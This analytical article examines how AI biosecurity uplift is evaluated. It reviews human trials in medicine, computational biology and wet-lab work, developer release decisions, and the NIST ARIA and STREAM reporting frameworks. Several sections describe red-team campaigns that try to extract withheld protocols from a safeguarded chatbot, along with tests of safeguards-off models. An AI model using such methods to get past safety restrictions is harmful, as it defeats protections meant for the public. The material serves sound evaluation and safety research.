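The first problem was getting the necessary information from participants. The models did about 26 percentage points worse, on average, when they had to learn about the case from a participant. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those, but never did in the other nine. Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark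 room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

Participants also often failed to apply the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, but participants included one in their final answer only about half as often. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7 per cent were relevant, so they would have done almost as well picking at random from the model's suggestions.

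The paper's abstract describes participants with chatbots as "no better than the control group", but they were significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhat under 48 per cent of that group succeeded. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, which matters more to a patient, and about 43 per cent of all responses were right. The models alone chose the right course of action in only 56.3 per cent of cases, so part of that failure was due to the quality of the models' answers.

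Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results, because they did not reproduce the real obstacle, which was the conversation between a person and the chatbot. The models' scores on matching questions from medical licensing exams were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. When a language model played the patient, the chatbots did better than they had with human participants, and the results correlated only weakly with the human ones.

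Participants were acting out a written scenario, and real patients can say more about their own headaches, so communication may have been a bigger problem in the trial than it would be in practice. Newer models may also ask better questions. But the trial shows that a model can answer well on its own without helping the people who use it.

### Biology tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found large uplift, although its participants also failed to get the best results from the models. The researchers gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

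The trial had two cohorts. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, typically did one long coding or design task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. Alternating allows each person's results with and without models to be compared, which helps in a group of ten, though it is not random assignment.

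In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was about 5 per cent for novices with only the web and a little over 17 per cent for novices with models, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, models raised novices' accuracy from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent, above the experts' 22.2 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become better virologists.

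On several benchmarks the novices would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

Elicitation and application partly failed here too, as in the medical trial, yet the novices still gained a great deal, probably because their ordinary tools helped them so little. People with web search and common sense could name a relevant medical condition nearly half the time, while novices with web search could answer only one virology question in twenty. With a baseline that low, a model can lose half its value in conversation and still improve results.

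The exception among the eight benchmarks fits this explanation. On a long virology task, participants scored 53.4 per cent with models and 58.2 per cent without. The researchers had given both groups the published paper on which the task was based, which probably removed most of the work that a model could have saved them. (They had also left out part of the instructions by accident, so the result is not very reliable.)

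Novices were poor judges of their own answers. Those who reported 100 per cent confidence were right about 45 per cent of the time with models and about 35 per cent without. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense when the model knows more than the user, but a user who can't judge the answers may not know whether it does.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty overcoming safeguards, and infer that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. This is weak evidence, because participants may have met refusals without mentioning them, and many benchmark questions may not have prompted any.

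This trial can't test whether the benchmarks resemble physical laboratory work, because its outcome is the benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues call the effect on that work an urgent open question. They also suggest that models may be lowering the tacit-knowledge barrier to weapons development, but that would follow from the scores only if the benchmarks resemble the work.

### Novices in a laboratory

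Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab (a laboratory for handling biological or chemical samples). Participants tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26 per cent of the time.

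After a second attempt, the count was four of five in the group using the model. The paper gives three of five for the control group, but its description of the attempts adds up to two. Experts helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the control group had better support than the internet alone provides. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim statistical significance and put more weight on their observations. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could process video kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none, an error that a written test would be unlikely to reveal.

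*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run for the research organisation Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone first had four hours of training in using models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the web, with AI summaries blocked.

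Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out what to do and which materials to request. The main endpoint was completing three tasks: keeping human cells alive and multiplying, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four.

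The models seemed to help most with cell culture. Success rates were 68.8 per cent with models and 55.3 per cent without (P = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. The gap was wider among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent (P = 0.025), but that comparison reintroduces self-selection because attendance was not randomly assigned.

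Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress. They split the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, divides the work differently and gives 16 of 17.) These results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step of a task has passed the early ones. A statistical model that allows for the order of the steps gives an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that access to models helped people get further.

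Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, including two outside the main endpoint. They estimate that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The pooled estimate is higher than the raw ratio because it draws on results from tasks where the models seemed to help, such as cell culture. If help with cell culture is a poor guide to help with assembling DNA, the estimate is too high.

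### What the laboratory result rules out

This result does not show that the models were safe, partly because there were so few completions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more completions in the group with models would have put it ahead.

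Still, the trial rules out large effects under its own conditions. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference in completion runs from −10 to +7 percentage points. Experts and forecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted that 12 per cent would finish without models and 27 per cent with them. That 15-point gain is well outside the interval, though a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent is just inside it. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat, which seems the right response.

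The models are also out of date. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Many people had assumed that novices failed because they lacked manual skill, and the original counts for the DNA task appeared to support this. Of the 77 participants with models, 60 requested materials, 56 of these seemed to have requested the right ones, and only 12 of those succeeded.

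The notebooks, however, show that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. By the last attempt, only 33 people were using the right pieces, and 29 of those were also using a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29 who could have succeeded. Choosing the pieces is a problem that a model can solve on a computer, but the models often gave wrong advice about it. For this task, at least, the quality premise failed at a step that didn't depend on manual skill.

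The 41 per cent is probably higher than the other participants would have managed with correct advice, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. To estimate uplift from these counts, an evaluator would also need the same counts for the group without models. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is good evidence that quality has improved and a reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but it doesn't measure uplift.

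No later laboratory trial with novices appears to have been published by early November 2026. Evaluators have instead been building benchmarks that look more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Such tests more plausibly resemble real laboratory work, but they still don't include a human user.

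The effect of limited training is harder to assess. Participants had only four hours of training, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped a model to diagnose a problem. More practised users might have got more help. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence against the need for more training, because heavy use is not the same as skilled use, and people who are struggling may ask more questions. Participants' own opinions are slightly stronger evidence. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, those with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

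Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for someone working alone. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask participants to combine them into one project. These conditions probably raised completion in both groups, but how they affected the difference between the groups is unclear.

### Novices and experts

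A trial of novices is also a poor guide to what experts might gain. An expert can ask a precise question and notice a wrong answer, so elicitation and application are less likely to fail. But experts also succeed more often without help, which leaves less room for AI to improve their results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. These people, who have laboratory skills but lack some particular knowledge, might gain the most.

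There is little direct evidence, and most of it concerns written work. In a trial Anthropic reported in 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote protocols for a catastrophic scenario, scoring 0.64 with access to models and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best protocols were not fully workable. In OpenAI's earlier trial with GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

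No published trial seems to have compared experts doing laboratory work with and without a model. The closest study is OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), in which changes proposed by GPT-5 made a cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. This is strong evidence of the quality of GPT-5's proposals because it comes from laboratory results rather than a grader's opinion. But the study compares two protocols, so it can't show what the scientists would have achieved without GPT-5. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

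People disagree about whether novices or people with more expertise matter more for risk. Novices are far more numerous. If one person in a million wanted to kill millions of people, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. A biologist would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal risks. Others reply that novice trials give a late warning, because a model that can guide a novice through a whole project will already have helped people with partial expertise past the few obstacles that stopped them.

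These arguments are compatible, since the numbers affect how large the risk could become and the timing affects how early an evaluator could notice it. The calculation also assumes that novices and experts are equally likely to want to do harm, and nobody knows whether they are. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use them. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

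For the same reason, uplift in a laboratory does not raise risk by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift.

### When poor answers still help

Ho and Berg's view that low benchmark scores are more informative than high ones relies on the inference that poor answers rule out uplift, even if good answers don't guarantee it. This inference is sound only if the answers are the best that users could get from the model and are poor compared with what those users could find without it.

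An answer can be poor by an expert's standards and still much better than a novice's. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts scored 22 per cent and novices with web search scored 5 per cent. A model that scored 15 per cent would be well below the experts, but novices who copied its answers would triple their score.

Users may also improve on what the model produces. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, assisted novices outscored even the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. Online access to the questions could also explain the result. A few participants found them posted in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early. The novices could also consult several models and the web, while each model alone had to answer from a single prompt. The comparison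 therefore shows that a model's score alone can understate what a person will achieve with it, but it does not show how much the conversation adds.

The inference fails most often because of weak elicitation. An evaluator who prompts a model badly, or allows it too little time, underestimates what it can do. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a preprint from the company Gamow Labs, gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 per cent of the grading criteria. Yet Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge.

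This finding calls for some caution because a hint can give away part of the answer, and the criteria follow what the laboratory actually decided, which may not have been the only good choice. If the finding holds, the low score is a bad reason to rule out uplift for experts, who can often supply the missing hint, but a somewhat better reason to rule it out for novices, who usually can't.

Software built around a model can also supply what the user lacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that "agentic scaffolding", which lets a model plan, call tools and act on the results, can make a system more capable than the model alone. An evaluator who wants to use poor output as evidence against uplift should therefore test the model with good tools and skilled prompting, and show that its score has stopped rising with further effort. Even then, poor answers are evidence against uplift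 only if they concern something users couldn't do for themselves.

### What developers assume when they cannot rule out uplift

Developers usually decide whether to release a model before most of this evidence exists. According to METR's post, developers have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. The laboratory trial took long preparation and then ran for eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. Developers therefore test some of the premises and assume the rest.

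When Anthropic said in 2025 that it could not rule out significant help from Claude Opus 4, it had benchmark scores as evidence of the quality of the model's answers. Its trials of written plans gave some evidence that people could elicit and apply those answers, and that they did better with Claude than with the internet alone. Anthropic had to assume that whatever makes a plan better might also make a real attempt more successful.

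That is a reasonable assumption for a precaution. A developer who says it can't rule out uplift only has to show that it has no good evidence that a necessary premise is false, not that all five premises are true. The laboratory trial, in which participants could use Opus 4, doesn't overturn Anthropic's statement. It is evidence against a large effect on novices' completion of three laboratory tasks, but it doesn't rule out a doubling and has no data on experts.

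A developer needs stronger evidence to rule out uplift. It has to show that a necessary premise fails for the most capable users it is worried about, and will keep failing as they get better at using the model. Anthropic made a claim of this kind about Claude Mythos 5.1. The company already treats several of its models, including this one, as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The remaining question was whether Mythos 5.1 crossed a higher threshold, called CB-2, by replacing the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon.

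Anthropic concluded that it did not, based mostly on red-team exercises in which the model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. This conclusion therefore depends on the quality premise being false, and it is open to the same objections as any inference from poor output.

Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the threshold, but criticised how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that an automated test of designing RNA sequences had not drawn out the model's full ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the units of text a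 model reads and writes).

The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, measured by cost. Their figures, $150 to $250 an hour for a scientist and $50 for the tokens, give a ratio of 6 to 15, excluding the cost of the processor. But cost is only a rough guide to whether the test was fair. It would be more useful to know whether the model's score was still rising when its budget ran out, and the reviewers ask Anthropic to publish results that would show this.

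They also object that Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it let outside groups examine an early version of the model for some other risks. An independent check would be especially useful because outsiders can't easily repeat a judgement that depends on a few experts' opinions.

The CB-2 threshold concerns teams of experts, who could supply the ideas themselves and use the model for the rest of the work. Even a thorough test of the model's ideas would not show whether using it this way gives them an advantage. In its post, METR calls for pilot trials with experts to begin now, but acknowledges that they will be harder to run than trials with novices because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

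The harm from misjudging uplift depends on how the developer releases the model. METR argues in its post that a developer that keeps control of a model can still tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. A developer that lets anyone download the model can't take it back, so it needs much better evidence before the release.

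## How red-team evaluations keep the three apart

Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on red-team exercises. Transcripts from such exercises can be evidence of both how a model behaves and how good its content is, but only if someone planned for both. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of these exercises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly.

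Suppose a developer has told its biology chatbot never to give out protocols for growing human cells. These protocols are a harmless stand-in for dangerous information, so a biologist can safely test any that the chatbot reveals. Twenty red-teamers each hold five conversations with the chatbot, 100 in total, and try to get a protocol.

### Before the first conversation

The developer first writes down a claim that a test could refute, such as that red-teamers with ordinary accounts, allowed 20 messages per conversation, will get protocol steps from the chatbot in fewer than 10 per cent of conversations. This specifies the construct (behaviour), the system, the conditions and a result that would count against the claim. "The chatbot is safe" is too vague to test because no particular result would refute it. If the developer also wants to say that any leaked protocol would be useless, it needs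 a separate claim with its own threshold.

A developer that reads the transcripts before choosing what to measure can pick whichever construct came out well. It can say that the protocols were poor if many conversations leaked one, or that leaks were rare if the protocols were good. Either claim might be true, but readers can't tell how many other claims the developer would have accepted. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar point about automated benchmarks in draft guidance. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* that the draft tells evaluators to begin by documenting the construct they want to assess and how they intend to use the results.

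The claim also determines which version of the model to test. Red-teamers testing a claim about behaviour need the system as the public gets it, with its filters and standing instructions. If a filter deletes a protocol before it reaches the user, that counts as a refusal, whatever the model wrote. Testing a claim about ability requires a model with its safeguards off, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have written.

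Testing a model only with its safeguards in place can make it look less dangerous than it would be once somebody gets past them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make this point in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Edwards (2026) writes in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently give NIST's AI testing centre models with reduced or no safeguards.

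A safeguards-off model can be a poor stand-in for the original. Developers often make one by training the original further, which may also change what it knows or how well it writes. Evaluators can check for this by giving both versions harmless biology questions. If their scores differ on questions that neither version refuses, the extra training has changed more than the model's tendency to refuse.

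### From conversations to scores

The developer next needs separate score sheets, filled in by separate graders. A grader who has just read "Certainly! Here is the complete protocol" and recorded a serious leak may then rate the protocol as better than it is. So one pair of graders reads the whole conversations and labels behaviour, while another pair sees only the protocol texts, identified by random numbers. No grader sees another's scores until everyone has finished. Having two graders per sheet also lets the developer estimate how often people disagree about the same response.

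Before the content graders start, an editor removes greetings, apologies, praise and general warnings from the protocols. The editor must not fix any mistakes and must keep any caution that is part of the procedure. For example, the editor can cut "consult a professional" but must keep "cells often detach at this stage", because a novice could act on it. To test whether tone affects the grades, the developer can give one group of graders the original version of some protocols and another group the edited version.

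The campaign also needs a rule for ending a conversation. If red-teamers stop at the first harmful-looking sentence, the content graders can't judge completeness, because the chatbot might have gone on to give more steps or to refuse. The success rate depends on the red-teamers' patience if they continue until something works. Running every conversation to a fixed limit, such as 20 messages, avoids both problems. Longer conversations on a dangerous subject also produce more dangerous text, which is a good reason to use a proxy task or restrict who can read the transcripts.

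A control group is necessary only if the developer wants to make a claim about uplift. The red-teamers can't double as the group with access, since their task is to extract a text and they may be unusually good at getting round safeguards. NIST now covers benchmark and uplift evaluations in separate documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until March 2026. In November, NIST followed it with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments on a separate draft until 22 February ("SI" means super intelligence).

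Finally, the developer reports every denominator: how many conversations the red-teamers started, how many the graders could score, how many contained a protocol, and how many different people were involved.

### One hundred conversations on three sheets

In the invented campaign, the chatbot refuses or redirects in 70 conversations, announces a protocol but gives only generalities in six, and gives actual steps in 24. A rule that ended the conversation at the first harmful-looking sentence would have counted 30 leaks.

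The content graders judge nine of the 24 protocols correct and complete. Eleven contain an error that would kill the cells, and four are too vague to follow.

| Sheet | Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Steps given in 24 of 100 conversations | Red-teamers like these, under these rules, get steps out of the deployed chatbot about a quarter of the time |
| Output quality | 9 of 24 protocols correct and complete | Graders judge about three in eight of the leaked protocols to be sound |
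| Uplift | No data | None |

The behaviour result refutes the developer's claim that fewer than 10 per cent of conversations would leak. If the 100 conversations were independent, a 95 per cent interval for the leak rate would run from about 17 to 33 per cent. But they came from only 20 people, and a skilled red-teamer may succeed repeatedly. The usual correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number per person and *ρ* is the correlation between conversations by the same person. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.25, the divisor is 2, so the 100 conversations are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 14 to 37 per cent.

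Even if none of 100 independent conversations had leaked, the true leak rate could still have been as high as 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence, so the developer could not have claimed that leaks never happen. That 3 per cent limit applies only to people who attack the way these red-teamers did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the red team had little access or few resources.

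The quality result is less precise because it rests on only 24 leaked protocols. Nine of them were sound, or 38 per cent (the interval runs from about 21 to 57 per cent), which estimates how likely a leaked protocol is to be sound. Those nine came from 9 per cent of all conversations, which estimates how often an attempt yields a sound protocol.

The developer then sends the 100 opening requests to the safeguards-off model, which answers all of them. Graders judge 60 of the protocols to be sound. This supports a claim about ability that the leaked protocols could not support, because they came from a protected model under attack. If the safeguards had blocked answers without affecting their quality, about 14 of the 24 leaks should have been sound (24 × 0.6). Only nine were. If the true rate were exactly 60 per cent, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least this large about 2 per cent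 of the time. Perhaps the red-teamers' elaborate wording confused the model, or the model left out some details. A developer that had tested only the protected version might have mistaken either effect for a lack of ability.

The uplift sheet is blank, which doesn't mean that uplift is zero. The developer would have to run a randomised trial to fill it in. Suppose 31 of 100 novices with access to the deployed chatbot and 30 of 100 with web search alone grow living cells. The difference is one percentage point, with a 95 per cent interval from about −12 to +14. That would support a claim that the deployed chatbot doesn't give novices like these a very large advantage. The trial would provide no evidence about the safeguards-off model, because the novices never used it.

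### Checking for a general impression

Even when graders use separate score sheets, their overall impression of a chatbot may affect every score. The matrix that Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959 can reveal this.

Suppose 40 chatbots go through the same campaign. Experts score every chatbot twice, once for behaviour (how often it leaks) and once for the quality of what it leaks, and a model judge does the same. That gives four scores per chatbot and six correlations between them. The table shows two invented sets of results.

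| Pair of scores | Sheets kept apart | Impression spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: experts and model judge | .75 | .45 |
| Quality: experts and model judge | .70 | .40 |
| Behaviour and quality, both from experts | .25 | .80 |
| Behaviour and quality, both from the model judge | .35 | .85 |
| Behaviour from experts, quality from the model judge | .15 | .35 |
| Behaviour from the model judge, quality from experts | .20 | .30 |

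When the sheets work, scores from two methods for the same construct agree much more closely (.75 and .70) than scores from one method for two different constructs (.25 and .35). In the other column the order is reversed, and the experts' behaviour scores predict their own quality scores better than they predict the model judge's behaviour scores. Each grader's two sets of scores seem to reflect a single overall opinion of the chatbot.

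A little arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Assume that each score adds together the construct, the grader's general impression and some noise, and that the experts' impressions are unrelated to the model judge's. Then behaviour and quality scores from different graders correlate only because the constructs really are related. Scores from the same grader also share that grader's impression. Subtracting the average of the last two rows from the average of the two rows above them therefore isolates the impression:

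- Sheets kept apart: .30 − .175 = .125
- Impression spreads: .825 − .325 = .50

In the bad case, about half the variance in each score comes from the grader's general impression, compared with about an eighth in the good case.

The weak point is the assumption that the graders' impressions are unrelated. If fluent prose impresses both the experts and the model judge, their scores will agree because of the style rather than the content, and the subtraction will understate the problem. This is another reason to remove the tone before grading content. In Huang and colleagues' study, scores on the nine criteria for emotional support mostly rose and fell together, and a matrix with sufficiently different graders could have helped show whether the models or the judges caused this.

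Adding uplift to the matrix would be much harder, because each of the 40 chatbots would need at least one human trial. For now, evaluators can use the matrix for behaviour and quality but must argue in other ways that uplift is distinct.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to combine several kinds of test in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for evaluation in three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the application has to discuss a series without revealing what happens after a chosen episode. In Meal Planner it has to respect the user's diet, and in Pathfinder it has to give accurate travel advice.

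The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses TV spoilers as a proxy for privileged information, such as information about dangerous biological materials. A tester can find out whether an application leaks a plot twist without putting anybody at risk.

NIST required every application to go through three levels of testing. Model testing uses a short script of prompts to check that the application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it much as they would at home, for example to plan their own trip.

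Trained annotators then labelled the conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. The annotators had separate categories for broken rules, usefulness, content, the course of the conversation and "interaction style", which includes whether an answer sounds confident or persuasive. Field testers rated qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy on seven-point scales. Red-teamers reported how many attacks they tried and how many worked.

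*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how these answers become the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. The researchers convert each answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and combine the answers to each question into a question score. They then combine the question scores into one score for annotators and one for users. The average of those two is the score for the testing level, though some steps in field testing use medians, and model testing has no user score. The index is the highest of the three level scores. The pilot used it for one kind of risk, that an application's output is not valid or reliable.

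Here are the results that NIST (2025) published for three of the applications.

| Score (0–10, higher is riskier) | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Index | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

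Greenberg and colleagues report that annotators and users were favourable more often than not, and that the recurring problems were unnatural dialogue, superfluous content and broken rules. They advise against ranking the applications, because each did a different task and the scores don't yet include a measure of uncertainty.

The three headline figures in the table also summarise different kinds of evidence, because Pathfinder's index comes from red teaming, TV Spoilers' from field testing and Meal Planner's from model testing. Taking the maximum of the three levels favours whichever has the most random error. If all three had the same true score and independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the index would on average be about 0.85 points too high. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores in Meal Planner's model testing, the source of its 6.30 index, came from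 small samples. In field testing, where people used the application, it scored 2.03.

The best feature of the design is that it keeps the components visible. For example, the typical field tester of TV Spoilers strongly disagreed that the application had revealed spoilers, which gives a score of 0.0, while the annotators' score for broken rules in the same level was 3.26. A tester who hasn't seen the series may not recognise a spoiler. The two groups may also have been scoring different things, because the questionnaire asked field testers only about spoilers, whereas NIST counts a rule as broken if the application reveals prohibited information or withholds permitted information. A single count of broken rules therefore includes both leaks and excessive refusals, which usually need opposite fixes.

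The annotators' scores for superfluous content seem to reflect the measurement method more than the trait being measured. All three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and between 7.41 and 7.42 in field testing. It would be odd for a travel planner, a television guide and a recipe assistant to be so alike. The score seems to depend on the testing level, or on how the annotators or the calculation handled the scale, and hardly at all on the application. Two annotators made only 65 annotations in the whole content category.

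The rate of broken rules in NIST's data also depends on the denominator. Annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In another 223 cases, an earlier answer had made the question irrelevant. The "yes" answers are 19 per cent of all 964 annotations, or 29 per cent of those with a clear answer. A separate table of calibrated annotations has 49 "yes" and 218 "no", which is 18 per cent "yes". None of these percentages is the share of conversations with a broken rule, because there were only 508 conversations and some must have received more than one annotation.

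ARIA's three levels are settings for collecting evidence. One setting can provide evidence on several constructs, so the levels don't correspond to the three constructs. Annotators labelled both behaviour and content in model testing and red teaming. Field testing comes closest to uplift because it involves people pursuing their own goals, but the plan by Schwartz and colleagues covers only what information those people encounter, how they perceive it and what they intend to do next. It includes no comparison with people who plan a trip using a map and a search engine. A tester might find Pathfinder quick and pleasant and still end up with a worse itinerary than usual.

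The annotation categories are closer to separate constructs, and recording style apart from usefulness is sensible. It is less clear that the annotators were kept separate, because seven of them filled twelve places across the five categories, so some worked in more than one. If the same person labelled a conversation for both risk and usefulness, their general impression of it could have affected both labels. NIST says it published a planning manual for evaluations of this type in September 2026, and anyone who follows it could easily improve on this design by separating the annotators.

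### What developers report

The 2025 system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 separate the constructs to some extent, reporting tests of refusals in one part and tests of dangerous capabilities in another. For at least some of the capability tests, both companies used versions of their models that refused less often. Readers can therefore learn separately whether a model usually declines dangerous requests and what dangerous capabilities it has.

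The main difference is that Anthropic's card has some evidence on text-based uplift in people, from the planning trial with internet-only participants, whereas OpenAI relied on the model's own answers. For one of its tests, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues think both kinds of test can be valuable, but complain that outsiders can't properly assess a trial whose methods are private or a benchmark whose changes are poorly documented.

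Their standard, STREAM, is an attempt to fix this. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report that follows it has to cover six areas:

- Relevance: which threat the test concerns, what results would rule the dangerous capability in or out, and an example question with a response.
- Construction and grading: how many questions there were, how the graders worked and how well they agreed, or whether anyone compared a model judge with human graders.
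- Elicitation: which version of the model the developer tested, how it prompted the model, and which safeguards were active.
- Performance: average or maximum scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.
- Baselines: how people did on the test and who they were, or why a human comparison would be unsuitable.
- Interpretation: what the developer concludes, what evidence would have changed its mind, whether it fixed this in advance, and any notable disagreements.

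The requirement to list active safeguards does the most to separate behaviour from ability. Without it, a reader who sees a low score can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, the testers prompted it badly or the safeguards blocked its answers. When a detail would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body and including that body's statement in the report.

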